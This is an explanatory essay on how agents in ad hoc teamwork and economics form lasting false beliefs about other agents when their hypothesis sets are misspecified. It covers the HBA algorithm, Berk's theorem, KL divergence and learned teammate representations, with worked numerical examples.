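# Misspecified models of other agents and the persistence of false beliefs about them

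## What does it mean to have the wrong set of hypotheses about another agent?

Suppose one agent, the incumbent, meets an unfamiliar agent, the newcomer. The incumbent can start with a list of hypotheses about what kind of agent the newcomer is, and use the newcomer's behaviour to decide among them. The list is misspecified if it omits the process that actually produces that behaviour. In that case, the incumbent can follow the rules of probability exactly after every observation and still grow more and more certain of something false.

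Computer scientists study this problem in ad hoc teamwork, where a robot or program must cooperate with teammates it has never met, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Economists study it in people and firms that learn and act using a wrong model of their surroundings. The computer scientists' main tool, the type, comes from game theory.

### Types and beliefs

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, analysed games in which the players do not know each other's aims or means. In one example, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs or financial resources. The right price for one firm depends on what it believes about its rival's costs, on what it believes the rival believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that chance draws each firm from a population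 of different types. A type specifies everything private about a firm: its costs, its resources and what it knows about its rival. Each firm knows its own type but not the other's, so it assigns probabilities to what it does not know and picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff.

In the main version of Harsanyi's theory, every player knows the true probabilities of all the types, so nobody can meet a type they had not considered. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, drop that assumption. Their agent does not know which types exist and has to guess a set of them, so the set can be misspecified. They also define a type mainly by behaviour, as a black-box program that takes in the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action the other agent might take next. A type is therefore a complete hypothesis about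 how another agent behaves, including in situations that have not yet come up. It can describe an agent that learns or bears grudges, because the probabilities may depend on the whole history. The hypothesis set consists of the types to which their agent gives a probability above zero before it has seen anything.

Suppose a midfielder in a soccer game is playing with a forward she has never met. She thinks he is either a passer, who passes the ball on 80% of his touches, or a dribbler, who passes on 30%. Her prior is the probability she gives each type before the game starts, say 50% each. The likelihood of a type is the probability of the forward's actions if he is that type. If he passes on each of his first three touches, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for the passer and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for the dribbler. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales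 the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior, which here gives the passer a probability of 95%.

Her best response is then the action with the highest expected payoff, given what she expects the other player to do. Against a passer, that might be to run into open space, and against a dribbler, it might be to hang back in case he loses the ball. While she is unsure which type he is, she calculates each action's payoff against each type and weights the payoffs by her posterior.

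### Ad hoc teamwork and its short lists

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged AI researchers to create an agent capable of ad hoc teamwork, meaning that it could work well with unknown teammates on a task to which each of them can contribute. Their examples included casual soccer among strangers and a cycling accident in a foreign park, where several passers-by run to help and all want the same thing, but they share no language and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. To test a candidate agent, Stone and his colleagues proposed taking a team that can do the task, replacing a random member with the candidate and recording the team's score, then repeating this with other teams and tasks. The candidate cannot reprogram its teammates, which other people may have built years earlier for other purposes, so it has to adapt to them.

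*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the problem to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and extends it to language models that must cooperate through ordinary language without an agreed protocol. In much of this literature, the agent that joins an existing team forms the beliefs. The terms "incumbent" and "newcomer" indicate only who is forming beliefs about whom.

Stone and colleagues described a good ad hoc teammate as having a toolbox, with one tool for each class of teammate and a method for telling which class is present. The main reason to keep the number of classes small is to save time. An agent that builds a model of a stranger from scratch may need many observations before the model is useful, and the match may be over by then. According to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, an agent that has the true type on its list, or one similar enough,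 can often find it after only a few observations. A small number of classes also saves computation, because an agent that plans ahead has to predict how each type would respond to each course of action, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

Experts write some types by hand, and learning algorithms extract others from records of past play or generate them from a description of the task. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) mentions one project that took its types from many students' submissions for an assignment. None of these approaches guarantees that a new teammate will resemble any type on the list. Type-based methods nevertheless assume, according to the same survey, that each new teammate behaves as one of the hypothesised types does. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork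 Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes these methods as assigning each unseen teammate to one of the types hypothesised earlier. Because the posterior probabilities must add up to one across the list, the methods divide all the probability among the listed types even when the teammate fits none of them.

The standard problem also assumes that all teammates share a common objective, which Mirsky and colleagues include in the definition of ad hoc teamwork. A forward whose contract includes a bonus for goals may dribble when he should pass, and seem to be playing against his own side, but he still wants the team to win. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) found very little research that allowed for teammates who mean harm, and argued that agents in the real world need to allow for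 them. Adding an adversary to the list of types therefore extends the original problem, which is reasonable for an agent that cannot assume goodwill. It also makes it possible for the agent to mistake a friend for an enemy, which an agent without that type could never do.

### A wrong prior and an incomplete set

An agent can begin with badly wrong beliefs and still have a sound hypothesis set. Suppose the forward is a passer, but the midfielder gives that type a prior of only 1% because of something she has heard. This low prior only delays her learning his type. Her posterior for "passer" rises to 68% if he passes on eight of his first ten touches, and to 99.8% if he passes on sixteen of his first twenty.

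Albrecht and colleagues prove a general version of this, extending a 1993 theorem by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. If the other agent keeps to one type, the hypothesis set includes that type, and every type in the set has a prior above zero, then the incumbent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. The incumbent may still be unable to identify the true type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, two types both cooperate for as long as the incumbent does. After a defection, one has a 10% chance of turning hostile for good, and the other has a 50% chance. An incumbent that never defects sees the same behavior from both. Even one that defects and provokes lasting hostility cannot be certain which type it faces, because either could have reacted that way.

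Correcting the belief also does not always undo the effects of having held it. The same researchers simulated a type-based agent playing 78 simple two-player games. Its hypothesis set contained ten types, always including the true one, and they tested ten methods of choosing the prior. The agent often identified the true type within three to five rounds, but the choice of prior could still significantly affect its long-run payoffs, because its opening moves had already influenced how the other player would treat it.

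An incomplete set of hypotheses causes a different problem. Suppose now that the forward passes on half of his touches, so he is neither a passer nor a dribbler as the midfielder understands those words. She starts from even odds. After twenty touches, ten of them passes, her posterior for "dribbler" is 94%, and after forty touches, twenty of them passes, it is 99.6%. Her calculations are correct, and more evidence of the same kind will make her more confident. A different prior over her two types would not fix this, because the hypothesis she needs has a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

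A set of hypotheses can be incomplete even when it contains every type the other player uses. Albrecht and colleagues describe a player who is randomly assigned one of two types each round, one that always chooses action A and one that always chooses action B. Suppose an observer's set contains only these two types. Once the observer has seen both actions, each type has assigned probability zero to something that happened, so Bayes' rule can't produce a posterior. The set is missing a third hypothesis, that the player switches between the two types. For cases like this, Albrecht and colleagues propose scoring each type by adding the probabilities it assigned to the observed actions instead of multiplying them.

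Economists draw the same distinction in statistical terms. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) define a model as a family of probability distributions, which is correctly specified if it contains the true distribution and misspecified if it does not. They separate misspecification from another source of lasting error. An agent whose hypotheses include the truth may still be wrong about situations that its own conduct never brings about, because it never collects evidence on them. Economists call a steady state of this sort a self-confirming equilibrium. Under misspecification, a false hypothesis may be the best the agent has even for explaining what it sees every day.

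### Measuring how badly a hypothesis fits

The usual measure of a hypothesis's misfit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood per observation that the hypothesis loses against the truth. For an event that either happens or does not, with true probability p and hypothesised probability q, the formula is

KL(p‖q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The first term covers the occasions when the event happens, which are a share p of the total. The event's true probability is p and the hypothesis gives it probability q, so the logarithm of p/q measures how much worse the hypothesis predicts the event than the true probability does. It is negative when the hypothesis predicts the event better, which happens when q is greater than p. The second term does the same for the occasions when the event doesn't happen. The sum is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise,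 and it is infinite if the hypothesis gives zero probability to something that happens.

For the forward who passes half the time, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.223 for "passer" and 0.087 for "dribbler". The dribbler is therefore the best-fitting type, meaning the one in the set with the smallest divergence. Its advantage of 0.136 per touch accumulates. Over twenty touches with ten passes, it comes to about 2.7 on the logarithmic scale, or odds of 15 to 1 in favor of "dribbler", which is the 94% that the midfielder arrived at. A theorem that Berk published in 1966 describes more generally where beliefs end up.

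Esponda and Pouzo warn that KL divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance. A forward who passed on 55% of his touches would be exactly midway between the two types in percentage points, yet the dribbler type would fit him better, with a divergence of 0.135 against 0.159 for the passer type. KL divergence heavily penalizes a hypothesis when events it makes very unlikely occur, and the passer type gives the forward only a 20% chance of keeping the ball.

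### The running example

The following example is an invention, with figures that keep the arithmetic short. An incumbent meets the same newcomer over many rounds. In each round the incumbent either engages, which means that it cooperates with the newcomer, or guards, which means that it protects itself. The newcomer sees which of the two it has done and then helps or harms. The incumbent sees the response in either case, but guarding shields it from the consequences. Its payoffs are:

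| | Newcomer helps | Newcomer harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent engages | +1 | −1 |
| Incumbent guards | 0 | 0 |

The incumbent's hypothesis set contains two types of newcomer, an ally that helps in 95% of rounds and an adversary that helps in 20%. Neither rate depends on whether the incumbent engages or guards, although the newcomer can see that choice each time. Under Bayes' rule, each act of help multiplies the odds in favour of "ally" by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. Each act of harm divides those odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, so one act of harm more than cancels one act of help.

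Suppose the incumbent is myopic, meaning that it cares only about its payoff in the present round. Let b be the probability it gives to "ally". It then expects help with probability 0.95b + 0.20(1 − b) = 0.20 + 0.75b. Its expected payoff from engaging is the chance of help minus the chance of harm, or 2(0.20 + 0.75b) − 1 = 1.5b − 0.6, and its payoff from guarding is zero. It therefore engages when b is above 0.4 and guards when b is below 0.4.

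Many newcomers would be worth engaging without being allies in this exact sense. If a newcomer helped in 60% of rounds, an incumbent that engaged it would gain 0.2 a round on average. Another newcomer might reliably help when the incumbent engages and defend itself when the incumbent guards. The hypothesis set includes neither, so the incumbent has to class each as an ally or an adversary. That classification affects how the incumbent behaves, which may affect what it sees next. Economists use the concept of Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe the steady states of this loop. The central questions are when an incumbent keeps classing a cooperative newcomer as an adversary, and what would correct the mistake.

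## How does a type-based agent act when its partner matches none of its types?

The standard algorithm for reasoning with types is Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA). It combines Harsanyi's types with Bellman's equation, which values an action by its immediate payoff plus the value of acting optimally afterwards. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) contains the original definition, and Albrecht and colleagues use HBA as a general description of the type-based method. HBA has no special procedure for a partner that matches none of its types, so it follows its usual steps. Depending on the task, the result can be anything from perfect play to an endless loop.

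### The game and the algorithm

HBA plays what Albrecht and colleagues call a stochastic Bayesian game. The game has a set of states, such as the possible positions of the players in a maze. At the start of each round, each player receives a type drawn from the type distribution, and only that player knows its type. Each player then chooses an action with probabilities that depend on its type and the whole history so far. The players receive their payoffs, and the game moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the actions. Rounds continue until the game reaches a terminal state, in which the task is complete. Under a pure type distribution, each player keeps one type for the whole game, while under a mixed distribution a player's type can change from round to round.

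The incumbent runs HBA. It knows the payoffs and transition probabilities and observes every state and action. It doesn't know the other players' true types or the type distribution, so it uses a list of hypothesised types and a posterior instead. In the 2015 definition, the user chooses the list. The argument given there for HBA rests partly on a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that beliefs eventually become correct under certain conditions, but nothing in the algorithm ensures that the user's list meets those conditions.

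With a single newcomer, HBA begins each round by calculating the posterior probability of each type θ given the history H:

Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) · P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) · P(θ′)

Here P is the prior, L is the likelihood, and the sum runs over every type θ′ on the list. HBA then calculates the expected payoff of each action a that the incumbent could take:

E(a | H) = Σ Pr(θ | H) · Σ π(r | H, θ) · Q(a, r | H)

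The outer sum runs over the types and the inner one over the newcomer's possible responses r. The term π(r | H, θ) is the probability that type θ gives to response r, and Q is the value of the two actions together:

Q(a, r | H) = Σ T(s, a, r, s′) · [u(s, a, r) + γ · max E(a′ | H, a, r, s′)]

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and u is the incumbent's immediate payoff. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The last term is the value of the incumbent's best next action a′ after adding the imagined round to its history and updating its posterior. Each E contains Qs, and each Q contains Es from one round later, so the calculation forms a tree of possible futures. Practical versions cut the tree off at a fixed depth or sample some of its branches. HBA takes the action with the highest E, breaking ties at random.

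Suppose the incumbent in the running example gives "ally" a probability of 35% and plans two rounds ahead with γ = 1. Engaging now is worth 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.6 = −0.075, and guarding is worth zero. The incumbent expects help with probability 0.4625. Help would raise the probability of "ally" to 72%, making engaging in the next round worth 0.478. Harm would lower it to 3%, and the incumbent would then guard. The next round is therefore worth 0.4625 × 0.478, or 0.221. The incumbent's current choice doesn't affect this value, because neither type reacts to that choice and the incumbent sees the response either way. Over the two rounds, guarding is worth 0.221 and engaging 0.146, so the incumbent guards. Planning further ahead would not change its choice, because it would still learn the same amount from guarding as from engaging.

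In other games, one action may reveal more about the partner than another. HBA accounts for this without a separate instruction to explore, because its tree includes the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation. Albrecht and colleagues note that this reasoning assumes the true types are on the list. An experiment that could only reveal an unlisted type therefore has no value in the tree. In the running example, the incumbent would see no point in engaging to find out whether the newcomer reciprocates, because neither of its listed types does.

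### Adding or multiplying the evidence

The formula for the posterior does not specify how to compute the likelihood. The product posterior multiplies the probabilities that a type assigned to the newcomer's observed actions, as the midfielder did with the forward's passes, while the sum posterior adds them. Albrecht and colleagues first compare the two assuming that every true type is on the list.

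Their Theorem 1 is the precise form of the guarantee mentioned earlier, that an incumbent eventually predicts well if the true type is on its list and every listed type has a prior above zero. It applies to the product posterior and a pure type distribution. For any margin ε above zero, however small, there is a round after which

P_HBA · (1 − ε) ≤ P_true ≤ P_HBA · (1 + ε)

for every future course of the game that can really occur. P_HBA is the probability that the incumbent gives to that course, and P_true is its real probability. The incumbent therefore predicts the entire future almost correctly, and not only the next move. The theorem does not say how soon this happens, and Albrecht and colleagues leave bounds on the error after a finite time to future work.

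An agent can predict its partner's actions correctly even if its posterior over types is wrong. In Example 1, the two grudge-bearing types have a 10% and a 50% chance of turning hostile for good after a defection. If the incumbent starts from even odds, defects once and sees the other player turn hostile, the odds become 5 to 1 in favor of the 50% type, a posterior of 83%. It stays there, because both types are then certain to remain hostile. The incumbent's predictions are perfect from then on, as they are for as long as it cooperates. But its plans can still be wrong, because before it defects it puts the risk of permanent hostility at 30%, the average over the two types, when the real risk is either 10% or 50%.

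In Example 2, the player described earlier switches at random between a type that always plays A and one that always plays B. The product posterior is therefore undefined once both actions have appeared, but the sum posterior is still defined. After ten rounds with six As and four Bs, the likelihoods are 6 and 4, so the posterior is 60% to 40%. In the long run it approaches even odds, which is the true distribution.

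Example 3 shows that the sum posterior can fail to converge on the true type even when that type is on the list. The list contains a type that always plays A and a type that plays A or B with equal probability, and the other player always plays A. After ten rounds, the product posterior gives the true type a probability of 99.9%. In the sum posterior, the true type has a score of 10 and the random type has a score of 5, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. After a thousand rounds, the scores are 1,000 and 500, and the probabilities are the same. The incumbent therefore keeps predicting A with a probability of 5/6, although every observation has matched the true type.

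Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the true distribution if average overlap and average stochasticity both shrink to zero over time. Average overlap measures how much probability several types assign to the same observed actions, and average stochasticity measures how random the types' choices are. In Example 3 they stay at 0.75 and 0.5. The ally and the adversary in the running example also overlap in every round, because each sometimes helps and sometimes harms. Starting from even odds, the sum posterior would level off at about 80% for "ally" if the newcomer were an ally and at about 25% if it were an adversary. Both figures lead to the right action, since the incumbent engages above 40%. If the newcomer helped in 60% of rounds, and so fitted neither type, the sum posterior would level off at about 57% and the incumbent would engage. The product posterior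 would instead move towards certainty about one of the two types. The sum posterior avoids this false certainty, but it also keeps the incumbent from becoming certain when one of the types is correct.

### How much the prior matters

Mirsky and colleagues report that agents of this kind commonly start with a uniform prior, which gives every type the same probability. Because a few observations can change the posterior a great deal, Albrecht and colleagues tested whether the choice of prior matters, using the study of 78 games mentioned earlier. Each game gives both players two actions, and each player ranks the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the games and disagree in the other 57.

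The researchers used three generators in turn to produce the types on HBA's list, apart from the true type. One made leaders, which punish any departure from a planned sequence of moves, along with followers and trigger players, which respond to departures in other ways. The other two used simulated evolution to produce decision trees and small neural networks. HBA played each game ten times against each of three opponents. One was a randomly generated type, which played for 100 rounds. The other two learned from HBA's past actions and played for 10,000 rounds, but only in games where they had no action that was best regardless of what HBA did.

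One of the ten priors was uniform, and a random prior put nearly all the probability on half of the types. Another four weighted types by the payoffs they would lead to if HBA played its best against them. The "Utility" prior used HBA's own payoff, the "Stackelberg" prior used the other player's, and the remaining two used the sum and the product of both. The last four priors came from a linear program that minimised the worst expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

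The prior's lasting effect on payoffs appeared with every type generator, opponent and class of game. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could steer play back to a better course. At other times it enlarged the effect, because differences between the types several rounds ahead began to influence the opening moves. The Utility prior consistently raised HBA's payoffs, while the Stackelberg prior consistently raised the other player's payoffs and increased the joint total. The random prior did not differ consistently from the uniform one, which suggests that the gains came from which types a prior favoured rather than from concentrating on fewer of them. Because HBA always had the true type on its list, the study does not show how a prior affects an agent whose list omits the true type.

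### Wrong lists that do no harm, and one that does

If the list omits the true type, Theorem 1 does not apply, and the posterior only ranks false types against each other. *Learning to Distinguish Between Belief and Truth*, a lecture by Albrecht (2016), gives the example of a robot playing rock-paper-scissors against a person who repeats the cycle rock, paper, scissors. The robot assumes that the person draws each move from some fixed distribution, so none of its infinitely many hypotheses is a cycle. It learns that each move comes up a third of the time. These long-run frequencies are correct, but they make every reply look equally good, so the robot's expected payoff is 0 a round. A robot that recognised the cycle would win every round, for a payoff of 1.

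In Example 6, Albrecht and colleagues consider a player who alternates between L and R, starting with L. HBA's list contains a type that always plays R and a type that repeats L, R, R. Each predicts the player's action correctly only about half the time. Example 7 adds the task of choosing the same action as the other player. HBA may guess wrong in the first round, when its two types disagree. In the second round, both types predict R and the player does play R, so HBA completes the task whatever its posterior is, before its types' later errors can matter.

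Now suppose the list contains only a type that alternates between R and L, starting with R. HBA expects R in the first round and plays R, but the other player plays L. In the second round, HBA expects L and plays L, but the other player plays R. This continues forever. In every round, HBA takes the action it believes will complete the task, but the opposite action would have completed it.

The type in this example gives zero probability to the player's first action, which should make the posterior undefined, as in Example 2. Allowing for a slip in 1% of rounds fixes this, but the trap remains. The type then gives each observed action a probability of only 1%, yet its posterior is always 100% because it is the only type on the list.

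Albrecht and colleagues call a list with this sort of trap critical. A list is critical if the incumbent may enter a set of unfinished states that it can never leave, even though at every point it has some action that could complete the task, both by its own estimate and in fact. The incumbent fails because its wrong types keep leading it to the wrong actions.

They suggest avoiding such traps by including a method on the list that learns the other player's behaviour from scratch. They say that any standard method would eventually discover the alternation in Example 7. This seems too optimistic given the rock-paper-scissors robot, since a method that only counts frequencies would learn that the player chooses L and R equally often. That hypothesis would be wrong about the player but still good enough to escape the trap. After every second round the method's counts would be level, so HBA would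 choose at random and match the player half the time.

### When wrong types lead to optimal behaviour

To work out when this happens, Albrecht and colleagues compare two versions of the same game. In the ideal process, the incumbent always knows every player's present and future types, while in the user process it relies on its list and its posterior. The other players follow their true types in both. The incumbent receives a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so with γ = 1 an action's expected payoff is the probability that the incumbent eventually completes it.

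Theorem 4 gives the weakest guarantee. Suppose the list is not critical and the incumbent only takes actions that really have some chance of leading to completion. Then if the ideal incumbent has any chance of finishing the task, the real one does too, though its chance might be tiny. Two further theorems place stricter conditions on the incumbent's actions. One guarantees that the incumbent will certainly finish if the ideal one certainly would, and the other guarantees that the two have the same probability of finishing when γ = 1.

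Theorem 7 also shows that if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the ideal process and the user process, the real incumbent is exactly as likely as the ideal one to have finished within any given number of rounds. A probabilistic bisimulation sorts the states into groups, and terminal states may only share a group with other terminal states. From any two states in the same group, the ideal process starting at one and the user process starting at the other must have equal probabilities of moving into each group. Both processes begin in the same state, so after any number of rounds they are equally likely to be in each group, including the groups of terminal states.

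The two processes can meet this definition even when the hypothesised types are wrong, because it compares only how the processes move from one group to another. The partner's true behaviour drives both processes, and the incumbent's beliefs affect them only through its own actions. Suppose that the forward passes on 70% of his touches, but the midfielder's list contains only a type that passes on 80%. If running into space is the best response to both, she moves exactly as she would if she knew the truth. The two incumbents do not have to take the same actions. If two routes to the goal are equally long and safe, the real incumbent may take one and the ideal incumbent the other.

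A designer can use existing software to check for a bisimulation, but only against partners whose true behaviour the designer already knows. An incumbent cannot run this check on a stranger. The theorem also covers only task completion, and Albrecht and colleagues leave payoff maximisation to later work. In the running example, where payoffs accumulate from round to round, a similar comparison is easy to make by hand. If the incumbent classes the newcomer that helps in 60% of rounds as an ally, the belief is false but does not lower its payoff, because engaging is the right action. If it classes that newcomer as an adversary and guards, it earns 0.2 less per round than it would by engaging.

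### Learned representations of teammates

Many recent systems do not use a hand-written list of types. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes a move from Bayesian updating over a discrete set of teammates to neural networks that encode each teammate's policy as a latent representation. This representation is a set of numbers that the network computes from its observations.

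Some systems replace only the likelihoods. In *RecBayes*, Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025) record an agent's experience with a fixed number of combinations of team and task, and train a separate policy for each. They then train a neural network to recognise from the agent's own observations which combination is present. The network ends with a softmax function, which converts its scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, and the agent mixes its policies in those proportions. Ribeiro and colleagues say they do not consider entirely new teammates. If the agent met one, the network would still divide all the probability among the combinations it was trained on. Because a softmax never gives any option a probability of exactly zero, the posterior could not break down as the one in Example 2 does, a breakdown that would at least reveal that something is missing from the list.

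Other systems learn their list of types from data. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent for a modified version of Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. TALENTS uses a variational autoencoder trained on recordings of a population of artificial players. One of the autoencoder's two neural networks compresses a stretch of play into a short vector, and the other uses the vector to predict the player's next few actions. A clustering algorithm then divides the space of vectors into strategy types, and TALENTS learns a response to each. With a new partner, it compares the partner's actions with the predictions from the centre of each cluster and uses the response for the cluster it currently considers most likely.

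TALENTS updates its beliefs with an algorithm called fixed share, which allows for partners who change their strategy during a game. Fixed share limits regret, the difference between the agent's total loss and that of the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight, with a limited number of switches. This guarantee holds even if the partner belongs to no cluster, but, like a posterior, it is relative to the available clusters. If every cluster predicts the partner badly, an agent with low regret predicts the partner about as badly as the best of them. The TALENTS paper's claim that the agent can give the best response covers only strategies "in the VAE distribution", those that the autoencoder can generate, and only if the agent identifies the strategy correctly.

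Rahman and colleagues do without clusters and represent a teammate's type as a continuous vector, which a recurrent neural network updates as the teammate acts. The network learns, without type labels, to give similar vectors to teammates that behave similarly. Two other networks use the vectors to predict the teammates' actions and the value of each combination of actions. According to Rahman and colleagues, this can work for an unfamiliar teammate if the agent has previously interacted with others that behaved similarly. They expect poor value estimates when the network fails to infer the types adequately. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, includes two other agents, MeLIBA and LIAM, that also infer a representation of the teammate and act on it.

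In these systems, the training population takes the place of the list of types. A continuous representation can be more flexible than a list with two entries. A network trained on forwards who pass at many rates might cope well with a rate it had never seen. But suppose that designers trained an incumbent only with newcomers that ignored whether it engaged or guarded. That training would not have taught the network to represent reciprocity. When the incumbent met a newcomer that reciprocated, the network would still produce some vector, and the incumbent would act on it. Because the designers never wrote down a hypothesis set, they would have to find the omission by working out which behaviours the training population lacked.

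Results with unfamiliar teammates are mixed. In *PACT* (2025), an agent with a learned representation of its team had the best average results on every task when paired with groups whose behaviour was new to it. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents meant to adapt during play improved little within an episode, even when the new teammates were fairly similar to those from training.

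### The right type and the wrong response

An agent can also identify the type correctly and still respond badly. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification*, call one form of this problem type confounding. Their example is a pet boarding shop whose owner has two policies for looking after cats. The first policy pleases 600 of 1,000 customers and the second pleases 500 of 1,000, so she concludes that the first is better for cats. When she separates kittens from adult cats, the second turns out to be better for both. Xing and colleagues give only the totals, but the following invented breakdown would produce them:

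| | Kittens | Adult cats | All cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 560 of 800 (70%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Second policy | 160 of 200 (80%) | 340 of 800 (42.5%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

In these figures, kittens are easier to please, and the owner mostly used the first policy on kittens. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The same thing can happen when an agent trains its response to a type, because the mixture of individuals it meets affects both the policy it adopts and how well that policy seems to do. More data of the same kind would not help, because the percentages would stay the same even if the owner saw ten times as many cats in the same proportions. Xing and colleagues argue that the problem affects both hand-written and learned types.

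The remedy is to estimate how well each policy works with each individual, then average the results over the same mix of individuals for every policy. If half of all cats are kittens, the first policy succeeds 45% of the time and the second 61%, so the owner would now prefer the second. The method assumes that differences between individuals are the only confounding factor and that the training records identify each individual.

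The owner's category "cat" is broader than a type in the strict sense, because kittens and adult cats respond differently to the same treatment. Her list therefore has an entry for the average cat but none for any of the cats she looks after.

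## Which wrong hypothesis does the evidence favour?

When a newcomer fits none of the types on the incumbent's list, the product posterior still moves towards one of them, and a theorem from 1966 identifies which one. The theorem applies most directly when the incumbent has no influence on the newcomer, like someone watching a stranger toss a coin. If the newcomer reacts to the incumbent, the incumbent's choices partly determine the evidence it sees, and the theorem needs an extension.

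### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what happens to a posterior when none of the hypotheses is correct. If the observations are independent and all come from the same true process, the combined posterior probability of the best-fitting types, those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, approaches one as observations accumulate. If the truth is on the list, the evidence favours it because its divergence is zero. Otherwise, the evidence favours the closest approximation. As before, a low prior only delays convergence to a type, while a prior of zero rules that type out.

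The reason is the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. A type's KL divergence, D, is the expected difference per observation between the log-likelihood of the truth and that of the type. After a large number of observations t, the total difference is close to tD, so the type's likelihood is about e^(−tD) times that of the truth. This ratio shrinks for every wrong type, but it shrinks most slowly for the type with the smallest D, which therefore ends up with nearly all of the posterior probability.

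Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works this out for two types, A and B. After t observations, for large t,

odds of A against B ≈ prior odds × e^(t(D_B − D_A)).

In her example, a signal's true probability is two thirds, but it is 80% under type A and 50% under type B. The divergences from the truth, in natural logarithms, are 0.049 for A and 0.057 for B, so the log odds in favour of A rise by an average of only about 0.008 per observation. Starting from even odds, A is typically ahead by about 2 to 1 after 100 observations and about 2,700 to 1 after 1,000.

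Esponda and Pouzo give a version that also covers infinite lists. Take a closed set C of types that contains none of the best-fitting ones. Let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest on the whole list. Then, for some constant L,

posterior probability of C ≤ L · e^(−t(ρ − ε)),

where ε is a random error that vanishes as t grows. The last line of their proof sketch reaches only half this rate, but for a finite list the full rate follows from the argument about odds.

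They illustrate the theorem with a fair coin and an agent who thinks the probability of heads is 25%, 30%, 60% or 90%. The divergences are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, respectively. Because 60% has the smallest divergence, the agent becomes certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and more tosses only strengthen this belief.

### Confidence and fit

A posterior of 99.9% for one type means that this type has predicted the data much better than the others on the list, though it may still have predicted the data badly. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) compares updating to natural selection. Hypotheses correspond to competing organisms, posterior probabilities to their shares of the population, and likelihood to fitness. Selection favours the fittest organism present even if all of them are poorly adapted.

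In an extreme case from Liang, an agent believes that a signal is either *a* or *b*, and that *a* appears with probability q in one state of the world and 1 − q in the other. Every signal it receives is *a*. If q is 70% and the agent starts from even odds, after twenty signals it considers the first state more than 20 million times as likely as the second. Yet under its model, the probability of such a run is less than one in a thousand even in the first state. The agent also grows more confident that 30% of future signals will be *b*, although it has never seen one.

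From the agent's point of view, this cannot happen. An incumbent whose list contains only the 95% ally and the 20% adversary is certain from the start that the newcomer's long-run rate of help will be either 95% or 20%, so it expects to learn the truth. Esponda and Pouzo point out that the mathematician Joseph Doob's older guarantee of convergence has the same limitation. It covers only what the agent's prior treats as possible.

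In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) distinguish the "Bayesian agent" in the calculation, which is sure that some hypothesis on its list is exactly true, from the statistician, who knows that the list is probably wrong. They argue that calculating the posterior probabilities of candidate models does not reveal what is wrong with the models. The statistician therefore has to check them separately, but an incumbent that runs HBA by itself has nobody to do this.

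Biologists have run into the problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, recall that the first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave one tree of five great ape species a probability of 0.9999, based on 739 positions in their DNA. The tree was biologically reasonable, but the probability seemed too high. Later analyses have often given their trees a probability of 100%. Yet different assumptions about how DNA evolves can produce conflicting trees from the same data, and at most one of those trees can be right. Yang and Zhu suggest that a major cause may be competition between models that are almost equally wrong.

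### Ties

Two types can also fit the evidence equally badly. Esponda and Pouzo consider a fair coin and an agent who believes the probability of heads is either 25% or 75%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails have appeared. If the agent starts with even odds, ten extra heads produce odds of 59,049 to 1.

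Because the coin is fair, each toss is equally likely to move the logarithm of the odds up or down by the same amount. This is a random walk without drift, which returns to its starting point infinitely often but also eventually passes every level above and below it. The agent therefore keeps switching forever between being almost certain of 25% and almost certain of 75%. A different prior would only change where the walk starts. Berk's paper already included an example of a posterior that never settles. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) reports random-walk behaviour in large samples when the competing models are equally misspecified.

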